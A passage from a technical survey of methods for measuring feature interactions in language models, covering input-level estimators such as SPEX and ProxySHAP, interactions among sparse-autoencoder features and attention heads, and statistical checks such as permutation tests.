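| Reviews, 512–1,013 words | 39,000–43,000 | 86 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 31% |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 36 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 13% |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 73 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 21% |

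SPEX was more faithful than the linear model in every row. But the variance that a good linear fit leaves unexplained comes only from interactions, so the last column suggests that SPEX missed most of the interaction variance in the longest inputs. The small number of coefficients it found there is weak evidence of sparsity, because it may have missed many smaller interactions. For inputs of up to 14 words, SPEX isn't needed, because evaluating every coalition takes fewer model calls.

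Shorter inputs make it possible to compare SPEX with methods that list every interaction. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX scored 0.93 and the faithful Banzhaf index for pairs scored 0.90. For HotpotQA inputs with 32 to 63 sentences, the index scored slightly higher than SPEX, at 0.59 compared with 0.57.

### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX reduces the number of calls by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set of words has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. To test this, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until its R² exceeded 0.9. They then took the sets with the largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did more than 80% of the time.

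Part of this hierarchy comes from using Fourier coefficients. For example, the extra 100 for a big house in a good location adds 25 or −25 to each of the four coefficients. An AND rule therefore looks hierarchical even if its features have no effect on their own. The test also covered only two fairly small models, DistilBERT and the image-text model CLIP.

Decision trees suit hierarchical interactions because they choose one feature at a time. A tree might first split on whether "not" is present and then, within each branch, on whether "good" is present. ProxySPEX uses gradient boosting, which builds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of those before it:

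1. Mask random subsets of the words and record the model's outputs.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from the mask, and choose their settings by cross-validation.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest, about 200.
4. Refit the values of these coefficients to the recorded outputs by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

Step 3 works upwards from the leaves and makes no model calls. At each split, it takes half the sum and half the difference of the two branches' coefficients. Suppose a tree for house prices splits first on location and then on size. The bad-location branch has an average of 200 and a size coefficient of −50, and the good-location branch has an average of 300 and a size coefficient of −100. Halving the sums gives an overall average of 250 and a size coefficient of −75. Halving the differences (bad minus good) gives a coefficient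 of −50 for location and 25 for the pair.

For film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. Total running time fell only about threefold with DistilBERT and fivefold with CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

Butler and colleagues also compared the methods at fixed numbers of model calls on reviews, DROP, HotpotQA and captioned images, with 60 to 512 features. They used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n calls for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 features and 9,000 to 36,000 for 500. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear regression that drops weak features, and its lead grew with the number of calls. SPEX became competitive with LASSO only at the larger numbers of calls. This result is less favourable to SPEX than that of the original SPEX paper, which reported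 that SPEX often beat linear models even with a sixteenth of its usual number of calls.

### ProxySHAP

Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP in May 2026. It also fits boosted trees to masked outputs, but computes the chosen interaction index directly from the trees. Each leaf of a tree applies to coalitions that contain certain features and lack certain others. A simple formula gives the leaf's contribution to the index, based only on how many features the leaf requires or excludes and how many of them are in the group being scored. A leaf that adds 100 when location, size and a garden are all present contributes 50 to the Shapley interaction index of each pair, as in the garden example. Adding up the contributions of all the leaves gives the trees' exact index.

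For one group, the direct method takes time proportional to the size of the trees. By contrast, a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d Fourier coefficients. On nine datasets, the direct method was usually between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast. It speeds up only the computation after the model calls, so it matters less when each call is slow.

The trees may still be wrong about the model. ProxySHAP can correct for this because the indices are linear:

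I(v) = I(v̂) + I(v − v̂)

The first term is the trees' exact interaction. The second is the interaction in their errors, which ProxySHAP estimates from the masks it used to fit the trees. If the sample included every coalition, the result would be exact no matter how poorly the trees fit.

### Why the correction becomes noisy

With a limited sample, the correction can add more error than it removes. For Shapley interactions of order k, its variance can grow as n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled coalitions, because the index gives considerable weight to a few coalitions that a random sample rarely includes.

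One of these is the coalition that contains only the two features of interest. ProxySHAP first chooses a coalition size at random and then a coalition of that size. With 30 features, this coalition comes up about once in 13,500 independent draws, and the estimate must multiply the coalition's error by 465 to make up for its rarity. With 1,000 features, it comes up once in 500 million draws and the multiplier is about 500,000. For triples, the corresponding coalition is even rarer, so the variance grows with n² instead of n. Thies and colleagues' proof assumes independent draws and a fixed set of trees, but ProxySHAP reuses its masks and doesn't draw the same one twice, so the proof is only a guide to ProxySHAP.

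In their experiments, the correction improved pairwise Shapley scores for up to about 90 features when the budget was large. For triples, it worsened scores above 30 features, even with large budgets. They therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, they advise using it only if the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than n^(k−1), which in practice meant more than 10,000 for medium-sized inputs.

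### The comparison on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ and other estimators on 54 datasets, usually with 30 inputs from each. They computed the true interactions either by evaluating every coalition, for up to 25 features, or by using models with exact formulas. ProxySHAP had the lowest error on most datasets at both small and large budgets, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ was sometimes better for pairs when there were about 30 features and many model calls.

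These results provide little evidence about long texts. Of the 54 datasets, 46 were tables, and the only text dataset had 14 features per review. The three datasets with more than 1,000 features all used boosted trees as the model to be explained, which favours a method that approximates the model with boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this but note that ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of model, though the inputs to those models were much shorter. They also ran ProxySPEX with default tree settings instead of tuning them as Butler and colleagues did. This made the trees identical across methods, but it may have put ProxySPEX at a disadvantage.

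A separate test on CLIP used inputs of 60 to 72 image patches and words, which is closer to the size of a long prompt. ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX for the same number of calls. Adding the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the explanations.

### When the assumptions fail

SPEX fails if there are too many large interactions. With 1,000 large coefficients instead of 100, the chance that a given coefficient is the only large one in at least one of its three totals falls from 97% to about 6%, so the decoder has little to start from. Using 12-digit labels would give 16 times as many totals but raise the number of model calls for 1,000 words to about 690,000.

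Tree-based methods can fail when interactions aren't hierarchical, even if there are few of them. Butler and colleagues simulated a function with ten random interactions of five features each and no lower-order effects, and boosted trees fitted it poorly. Each interaction worked like a five-way XOR, where no single feature helps predict the output, so a tree's first split doesn't improve its fit. SPEX is better suited to this case because the function has only ten Fourier coefficients. If the trees are inaccurate, ProxySPEX and uncorrected ProxySHAP report the trees' interactions rather than the language model's.

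A method can have a high R² and still miss an important interaction. Suppose a prediction depends on ten words all being present. SPEX and ProxySPEX use uniformly random masks, which keep all ten words only once in 1,024 times. Missing this interaction therefore hardly lowers R², even though the interaction fully applies to the original text. ProxySHAP samples nearly complete texts more often and keeps all ten words in one mask out of 11. For any of these methods, tests on lightly masked texts are therefore also worth running when the goal is to explain the prediction on the original text.

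### Choosing a method

The first step is to choose the features, since this choice has the largest effect on the amount of computation needed. A feature can be as large as a whole retrieved document, as Sarpong and Commey note. An analyst can start with sentences or documents and then study the words inside the ones that matter. The table lists a suggested method for each number of features.

| Features | Pairs | Triples and larger groups |
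|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | Evaluate all coalitions (at most 32,768 calls) | Evaluate all coalitions |
| 16–30 | ProxySHAP with the correction, or KernelSHAP-IQ if calls far outnumber pairs | ProxySHAP, with the correction only if the budget is large |
| 31–100 | ProxySHAP, with the correction only above about 10,000 calls | ProxySHAP without the correction |
| More than 100 | ProxySPEX or uncorrected ProxySHAP, starting at about 2n log₂ n calls | The same, or SPEX if the trees fit poorly and tens of thousands of calls are affordable |

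The last row is the least certain, because nobody has compared all three of its methods on long texts. For 1,000 words, 2n log₂ n is about 20,000 calls. If that is too many, using coarser features is safer than using a smaller sample. With more than 1,000 features, Thies and colleagues got much better results from 2,000 trees of depth three than from the default of 100 trees of depth six. However, a tree of depth three cannot represent an interaction of more than three features.

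Software is available for all of these methods. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points to code for SPEX and ProxySPEX in the SHAP-IQ repository, and KernelSHAP-IQ is part of the same library. With any of them, the analyst should set aside a few hundred masks and use them to compare the method's R² with that of a linear model. If the two are about equal, the reported interactions don't help predict the language model's output, and the analyst should try more model calls or coarser features before interpreting them.

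## Measuring interactions between features inside a network

Word-level interactions show which parts of a prompt act together, but not how the network combines them to produce its output. To study this, researchers measure interactions between features of the network's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Individual neurons are a poor choice of feature because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, explain that this is probably because a language model represents more features than an activation has dimensions.

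A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, chosen from thousands that it has learned:

activation ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, dᵢ is the feature's fixed direction, and b is a constant. Most of the z's are zero for any given token. A crosscoder does the same for several layers at once, with one shared set of z's and a separate direction for each feature at each layer.

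The decoder that computes this sum is linear, so the features' contributions to the activation are additive. Their effects on the model's output may not be additive, because the later layers are nonlinear. Two SAE features that feed into the same ReLU can interact there, as location and size did in the house-price network.

### SAE Additivity Residuals

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how far the effects of SAE features are from additive. For each prompt, the procedure is:

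1. Take the 16 most active features at one layer and one token.
2. Draw a random coalition that keeps each feature with probability 1/2. Subtract the contributions zᵢdᵢ of the other features from the activation, and leave everything else unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
3. Run the remaining layers and record one output, such as the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb.
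4. Repeat for 384 coalitions. Use 256 of them to fit a first-order model, with one coefficient per feature, and a pairwise model, which adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs.
5. Test both models on the other 128 coalitions.

The SAE Additivity Residual of order r is the share of the output's variance that the best model of that order leaves unexplained:

SAR_r = mean squared error of the best order-r model / variance of the output

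If SAR₁ is 0.05, individual effects explain 95% of the variance. If the rest of the network is linear over the tested activations, SAR₁ is zero.

Ma and colleagues prove that SAR_r equals the share of variance that comes from interactions above order r. A pair's average mixed difference is its Banzhaf interaction index, and each pair adds the square of this index, divided by 16, to the variance. For the four house prices, SAR₁ equals H², although SAR₁ measures variance across coalitions for one input and H² measures variance across different inputs.

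The main experiments cover six behaviours in each of three models, for a total of 18 settings. The table gives the median SAR₁ over 1,000 prompts for each setting.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Making the verb agree with its subject | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
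| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Naming the indirect object | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Judging which number is greater | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Individual effects explain at least 91% of the variance in every setting. The interactions are small, but a control with a linear output gave residuals of almost zero, which shows that the interactions are real.

These figures come from fairly late layers. For copying, fact recall and indirect objects, SAR₁ was between 0.11 and 0.28 at layer 8 or 9. It was lower at the latest layer tested than at the earliest in eight of nine comparisons, for example falling from 0.177 to 0.020 for copying in Mistral. The exception was copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256. The usual decline is probably partly because a late activation passes through fewer nonlinear layers afterwards.

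### The rotation control and the value of pairs

A low SAR₁ might only mean that the rest of the network is nearly linear around the activation, in which case any way of dividing the activation would give a similarly low SAR₁. Ma and colleagues tested this by using random rotations to split the sum of the 16 contributions into 16 different pieces. The rotations preserve both the sum and the space that the contributions span. With three features, for example, each new piece could be two-thirds of each of two contributions minus one-third of the other.

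In all 18 settings, with 100 prompts each, the median SAR₁ was lower for the SAE features than for the rotated pieces. For verb agreement in Mistral, it was 0.0218 compared with 0.1196. But the medians were nearly equal for Mistral's number comparisons, at 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the SAE features did better than the typical rotation on only 54% of those prompts.

The control shows that additivity depends on how one divides the activation, as it does for input features. It's weaker evidence that SAEs find the network's natural units, because keeping only some of the rotated pieces can leave a negative amount of a feature, or more than its full amount. Such activations may be unlike any the model normally produces, and the model's behaviour on them may cause part of the gap.

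Adding pairs improved predictions in all 18 settings. Ma and colleagues measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of the held-out coalitions. On average it rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959. The improvement matters more when someone uses the model to pick the coalition with the highest output. The average shortfall from the best available choice fell from 2.7% of the output's range to 0.5%. Pairs also did better than the same number of randomly chosen third-order interactions, so extra coefficients alone don't explain the improvement.

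The size of the remaining residual is less certain. The pairwise model fits 137 coefficients to only 256 coalitions, so some of its error comes from fitting rather than from higher-order interactions. When Ma and colleagues drew new coalitions for the same prompts, the pairwise residual typically varied by 18%, while rank fidelity varied by only 0.16%.

An SAE that reconstructs activations well doesn't necessarily have additive features. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, SAR₁ correlated with how often the first-order model got the direction of a change wrong (0.27 to 0.43, depending on the behaviour). Reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with this (−0.11 to −0.01).

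### The same feature in different prompts

SAR₁ measures interactions among 16 features in one prompt, so a low value doesn't mean that a feature has the same effect in another prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature they studied from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the logits of possible next tokens changed. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction.

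Features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions, while the effects of features involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt were mostly scattered. The scatter makes sense because a feature that helps copy a word should raise the logit of whichever word the prompt contains. Such a feature interacts with its context, which SAR₁ treats as fixed.

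### Combining steering features

Researchers also steer a model's behaviour by adding feature directions to its activations, and they may want to combine several. Ma and colleagues took 16 published features intended to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Each feature acts at a different layer. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions for 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations.

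| Model of the combinations | Unexplained variance | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Pairwise | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

Individual effects leave 64% of the variance unexplained here. In a smaller test with six of the features, they left 26% unexplained. The difference from the earlier 18 settings has at least two possible causes. First, the steering features are added at many layers, so later ones act on activations that earlier ones have already changed. Second, accuracy depends on yes/no outcomes, whose thresholds create interactions.

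Modeling pairs of features raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry questions but lowered it in four of the 14 subjects, most of all in law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Someone who plans to combine steering features should therefore test the chosen combination directly, even if they have a pairwise model.

### One dominant feature per neuron

SAR₁ doesn't show where in the later layers an interaction arises. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) presents a metric that locates interactions at individual neurons. The metric came from an attempt to use only a crosscoder's description of a model to prove how well the model performs. Such a proof is short if each feature's effect can be computed separately, but interactions make separate computation inaccurate.

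The metric applies to the hidden units, or neurons, of the network's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. For a ReLU neuron, the derivation is as follows:

1. Write the neuron's input as c₁ + c₂ + … plus a constant, where cⱼ is the contribution of feature j.
2. Keep only the largest contribution in absolute value, that of the dominant feature i. The neuron's output now depends on one feature, so there are no interactions.
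3. ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. The error from dropping feature j is therefore at most |cⱼ|.
4. Multiply by the size of the neuron's output weights, ‖w‖, to get the largest possible error in the layer's output. Divide by the layer's average activation size, N, so that layers can be compared.

I(i, j) = (‖w‖ / N) · |cⱼ|

This is an upper limit on an error, and it can differ considerably from the mixed difference. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron with no constant, and ‖w‖/N is 1. The neuron outputs 5 with both features, 3 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 0 with neither, so the mixed difference is zero. If the contributions are 3 and −2, the outputs in the same order are 1, 3, 0 and 0, and the mixed difference is −2. The metric is 2 in both cases. Neural Interaction Detection has the same weakness because it also ignores whether the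 ReLU changes slope.

This may affect which pairs the metric ranks highest. In a crosscoder for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the top pair was a feature for "loved" and one for "liked". The next two pairs were also grammatically similar, such as two features for "to". Similar features may contribute to the same neurons without interacting as measured by a mixed difference.

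The metric takes little enough compute to use during training. The researchers added a term to the crosscoder's training objective that penalizes all non-dominant contributions, with strength λ. They then tested how much of the language model's performance remained when they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron for each token. In the model's second layer, an ordinary crosscoder kept 10% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, while one trained with λ = 200 kept 63%. Ablations based on Shapley-Taylor indices gave similar results.

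The penalty has a cost, which depends on its strength. The dominant feature's average share of the total contribution to a neuron was 30% without a penalty:

| Dominant feature's share | Increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| 60% | Almost none |
| 80% (λ = 1,000) | About 20% |
| 92% (λ = 2,000) | About 25% |

The penalty does more damage than the reconstruction error indicates. At λ = 1,000, the full reconstruction of the second layer recovered only half as much of the language model's performance as it did without the penalty. The features remained about as easy to describe. When GPT-4o used written descriptions to predict which tokens activate a feature, it identified 88% of the activating tokens, compared with 90% for the ordinary crosscoder.

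The penalty favors features that interact less and leaves the language model unchanged, much as replacing x₁ and x₂ with their sum and difference makes x₁x₂ additive. Reducing interactions this way doesn't always work. In a small network trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component. The reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%, which suggests that the network relies on these interactions.

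Trade-offs were similar in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, but nobody has tested the penalty on much larger models. The metric also doesn't cover attention or normalisation layers. The researchers have used it to look for hidden triggers in a model, which a later section discusses.

### Query and key features in attention

Attention layers move information between tokens. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens, using the query vector of the token that receives information and the key vector of the token that supplies it. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

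The score is the dot product of the query and the key, and each of these is a linear function of its token's activation. If we replace both activations with sums of SAE features and multiply out, we get one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ · (W_Q dᵢ)·(W_K dⱼ) + terms for constants and reconstruction errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query token, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key token, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the weights give a coefficient of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Removing either feature removes the whole term, so each term equals the pair's mixed difference. For two different tokens, the score has no higher-order interactions if the normalisation before the attention layer is held fixed.

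Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues used this expansion to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Their earlier diagrams of the model's computation showed which information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to a particular token.

In one example, researchers asked a model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found two groups of attention heads that check whether the colour and the object fit together. In the first group, "yellow" features in the query and "banana" features in the key raised the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. In the second group, these effects were reversed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana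 and then compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this.

Another prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Some heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of 3–10% of the heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. Freezing the attention of all the other heads reduced the number they needed to change by more than half. They suggest that later heads normally compensate for disabled ones, redundancy that an analysis of one head's score would miss.

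Part of the calculation doesn't require a prompt. Liu and Deng multiply each SAE feature's direction by the next layer's query and key weights to see how the feature could affect attention. They found that features' involvement in attention peaks in the middle layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a similar expansion and reports that the matrix of feature pairs is sparse. In one example text, one pair's interaction was much stronger than any other's.

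The main limitation is the softmax, which makes each token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores. Adding 3 to a token's score raises its attention weight from 5% to 51%, but from 90% only to 99%. The same feature interaction can matter a lot in one prompt and hardly at all in another. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other tokens' scores, but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. Large reconstruction errors can also hide the source of a feature.

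### Contrastive covariance

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split attention scores without an SAE. The researcher first chooses a property, such as the category of a word, and then compares two kinds of query-key pairs:

1. Collect queries with keys that match them in this property, such as a query about fruit and the key for "apple". Multiply each query vector by its key vector to form a matrix, and average the matrices.
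2. Do the same with keys that don't match, keeping other factors as similar as possible.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. What remains reflects the effect of the match.
4. Use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its strongest directions, to find where the queries and keys encode the property.

In Llama 3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues applied this to heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping these components between the keys of two words moved much, but not all, of the attention from one word to the other, so these heads also use other features.

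Lee and colleagues also studied prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds one of them. Some attention heads find the box partly by the object's identity and partly by its position in the list. Exchanging the components for identity and position shifted most of the attention to another box, while exchanging random components of the same size had a negligible effect. They could then divide each attention score into a part due to identity, a part due to position and an unexplained remainder. If the directions for the two properties overlap, the shared part is counted towards whichever property they remove first.

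The SAE expansion can reveal interactions that nobody expected, such as those in the banana example, but it needs a trained SAE, whose errors carry over into the results. Contrastive covariance needs no extra training and can handle a property that takes up several directions, but it finds only properties that the researcher chooses to test. In artificial tasks, it recovered the correct number of directions only when the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties separate.

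### Interactions inside the decoder

The methods so far assume that features add up within an activation. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, drop that assumption and add products of features to the decoder:

activation ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼeᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

The vectors eᵢⱼ and gᵢⱼₖ are the directions for pairs and triples. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, so the decoder builds these directions from a small shared set, typically 64. For GPT-2 Small this adds about 3% more parameters.

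The main example in the polynomial SAE paper is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can learn a separate feature for the company, or it can add a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, but that sum doesn't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both stars and coffee. The polynomial SAE also has a direction for the product of the two features. Whether "star" and "coffee" interact therefore depends on the type of SAE, even though the language model is the same.

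Across four language models and three types of SAE, the polynomial version reconstructed activations about as well as the ordinary one. Its single features also classified texts better, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) about 8 points higher. The strength of a pair's interaction barely correlated (0.06) with how often the two features were active together, so the product terms don't just reflect co-occurrence. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the pairs for how well their combination matched the meanings of the two features, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1.

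Koromilas and colleagues also tried steering GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts, and the polynomial SAE did better than an ordinary one for 21 of them. But they steered with the sum of the two features' directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, and left out the interaction term eᵢⱼ. The test therefore suggests that training with product terms improves the individual features, but it doesn't show that the interaction terms themselves affect the model's behaviour.

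### What each measure holds fixed

| Measure | What it holds fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SAE Additivity Residuals | The prompt and everything in the activation except 16 features | Interactions with other features or tokens, and where an interaction arises |
| Crosscoder metric | The contributions to each neuron in one MLP layer | Whether the neuron's slope changes, and what attention and later layers do |
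| Query-key products | One head's weights and the scale set by normalisation | Competition between tokens, and compensation by other heads |
| Contrastive covariance | Other properties of the queries and keys, as far as possible | Properties that the researcher didn't choose |
| Polynomial SAE | The activation to be reconstructed | Effects on later layers and on the output |

Only SAE Additivity Residuals measure interactions in the model's final output, so they are the best starting point for a claim about behaviour. If SAR₁ is large, the fitted pairwise model shows which features to examine, and query-key products or the crosscoder metric can then help locate the interaction. A feature pair that scores highly on either of these measures may still have little effect on the output, so the last step is to remove the two features separately and together and compute the mixed difference.

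## Checking an interaction measurement

A mixed difference computed from four model outputs is exact for those four inputs. Rankings and averages are less certain because the score may be flawed, the sample may be unrepresentative, and the network may have learned interactions that another training run wouldn't reproduce. The five checks below can reveal these problems.

### Known answers

First, we run the method on a formula whose interactions we know, without a network. If the method misses an interaction or reports a false one, the error comes from the method. For example, the pairwise H-statistic fails on x₁x₂x₃, where every pair scores zero. If the method needs a network's weights, we can set the weights of a small network by hand, as in the house-price example. We then train a network on data generated from the formula and run the method again. If the method passed the first check,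 any new errors probably come from the network, which either failed to learn an interaction or learned one that isn't in the formula.

A common choice is the Friedman function, the ten-feature formula that Inglis and colleagues used to test the H-statistic. Only features 1 and 2 interact, and five of the features have no effect. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, trained five kinds of network on 7,000 noise-free examples. For each pair of features, they averaged the absolute mixed difference over 256 test inputs, each with its own reference input from the training data. Features 1 and 2 account for 100% of the total score when it is computed on the formula itself, but much less when it is computed on the trained networks.

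| Network | True pair's share | Top-ten overlap, new training run | Top-ten overlap, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Residual | 31% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Product-unit | 32% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Complex-valued | 27% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Complex-valued product-unit | 61% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Product units multiply their inputs instead of adding them. The overlap is the number of pairs that appear in both top-ten lists divided by the number that appear in either.

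The true pair ranked first in every network, in all 25 combinations of five training runs and five samples. Its strength was also nearly the same in each network, so the networks differ mainly in how much false interaction they learned. In the ordinary network, false interactions make up 69% of the total strength but are spread over 44 pairs, so the true pair is about 20 times as strong as the average false one. The top of the ranking is therefore reliable, but the total would greatly overstate how much interaction the data contain.

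Overlap between the top-ten lists from different training runs is weak evidence that the listed interactions exist in the data. Only one pair truly interacts, so at least nine of the pairs in any top ten are false, yet two runs typically shared eight or nine of their ten pairs. One possible reason is that the five relevant features form exactly ten pairs, and the networks may fit the features' main effects imperfectly in similar ways each time.

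A second test shows what happens when a network fails to learn an interaction. Li and colleagues generated data from x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆x₇ and added 20 irrelevant features. Nine pairs of features share a product, and the mixed difference would rank all nine first if it were applied to the formula itself. With four of the five networks, only three of these pairs ranked in the top nine. Those four networks had probably learned little of the four-way product, so a better interaction score wouldn't have helped. Their root mean squared errors were 0.13 to 0.14, while a network that learned the first product perfectly and ignored the second would have an error of about 0.11. The complex-valued product-unit network had an error of 0.08, and all nine pairs ranked first.

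Applying several scores to the same trained model also separates the two kinds of error. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) did this for twelve functions and measured the share of true pairs that ranked in the top 15. With boosted trees, the unnormalised H-statistic recovered 88% and H² recovered 48%, because H² ranks a pair lower when its features have strong main effects. With neural networks, the unnormalised H-statistic recovered 95%, Integrated Hessians 94% and Neural Interaction Detection 67%. This suggests that interaction scores are better computed from a network's predictions than from its weights, which Neural Interaction Detection uses, although that method may do better on networks trained with its own penalty on unnecessary weights.

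The known answers need checking too. Ten of the twelve functions come from the benchmark that Tsang, Cheng and Liu used for Neural Interaction Detection. The benchmark counts two features as interacting if they appear in the same term. Gao and Sun computed the actual interaction strength of the 104 pairs that meet this definition. For 40 pairs, the strength was below 2% of the function's standard deviation. Two of those 40 didn't interact at all, because their terms are additive over the range of inputs used.

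### The level expected by chance

A trained network almost always has some interaction between any two features, even if the data contain none. We therefore need to know how large a score can be by chance. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, introduced a procedure for this called PINT (permutation-based interaction detection):

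1. Vary one feature across its range while keeping the rest of a row fixed, and plot the model's output. Repeat for many rows. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, the curves are parallel. The score is the variance between the curves after centring each one.
2. Shuffle the target values among the rows. This breaks their connection to the features but preserves the correlations between features.
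3. Train a new model on the shuffled data and compute the score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times.
5. Conclude that the feature interacts if its original score exceeds at least 96 of the 100 shuffled scores.

PINT tests whether a feature interacts with any others but doesn't identify which ones. It also tests each feature separately at the 5% level, so one or two false positives would be normal among 30 features that don't interact.

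In one simulation, the target was x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂, feature 3 was a noisy copy of feature 2, and feature 4 had no effect. A model could easily use the copy in place of the original and learn an interaction between features 1 and 3. PINT correctly rejected features 3 and 4 in all 30 repetitions and nearly always accepted features 1 and 2. The H-statistic was above zero even for feature 4, and for feature 3 it was high enough to pass some cut-offs. Herbinger and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate for the H-statistic because it has no standard cut-off.

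They then ran 1,000 repetitions of each of several other simulations:

| Simulated data | PINT's false positives |
|---|---|
| Pure noise | About 5%, as intended |
| One interaction, independent features | Fell towards zero as the interaction grew |
| Linear main effects, correlation up to about 0.9 | Never above 5% |
| Curved main effects, correlation about 0.9 | Above 5%, especially with the score described above |
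| Feature 3 nearly equal to exp(x₂), true interaction x₁ · exp(x₂) | Above 5% for feature 3 |

In the last case, the product x₁x₃ is almost equal to the true interaction and simpler to learn. A model that learns this product contains an interaction with feature 3, so PINT correctly detects an interaction in the model that isn't in the data. All of these simulations used support vector machines, so the error rates for neural networks could differ.

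Another limitation of shuffling is that it removes the main effects along with the interactions. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate stays within 5% if a model is no more likely to learn a false interaction from the real data than from shuffled data. They expect this condition to hold usually, because real effects make a model less likely to use irrelevant features. But curved main effects can produce false interactions, as Gao and Sun observed in boosted trees, and shuffled data has no main effects that could produce them. The older test by Friedman and Popescu avoids this problem by generating its artificial data from an additive model.

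That test is harder to use when there are many pairs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that with B artificial datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.01 for 100 datasets. This is too large to remain significant after correcting for tests of all 1,225 pairs of 50 features. Gao and Sun calculate that finding three interactions among those pairs would take about 63,000 training runs. When they used H² with 100 runs and assumed a normal distribution, they detected all three true interactions in their simulated data but flagged an average of 74 pairs. On data with no interactions, they got false pairs every time. Most of the false pairs joined two irrelevant features, a weakness of H² that Inglis and colleagues had also found.

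Large language models are too expensive to retrain even 20 times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests cheaper comparisons, such as randomising all the weights or only those in one block. If an interaction is just as strong in the randomised networks, it may come from the architecture rather than from anything the model learned. This comparison can't show whether training on different text would have produced the same interaction.

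### Held-out masks

Methods that explain a single prediction often fit a simple model to the outputs for randomly masked inputs. With 20 features, a model of main effects and pairs has 211 coefficients. It can usually fit 211 masks perfectly even if the outputs are random numbers, so a good fit to those masks is no evidence of an interaction. The test must use masks that played no part in the fit:

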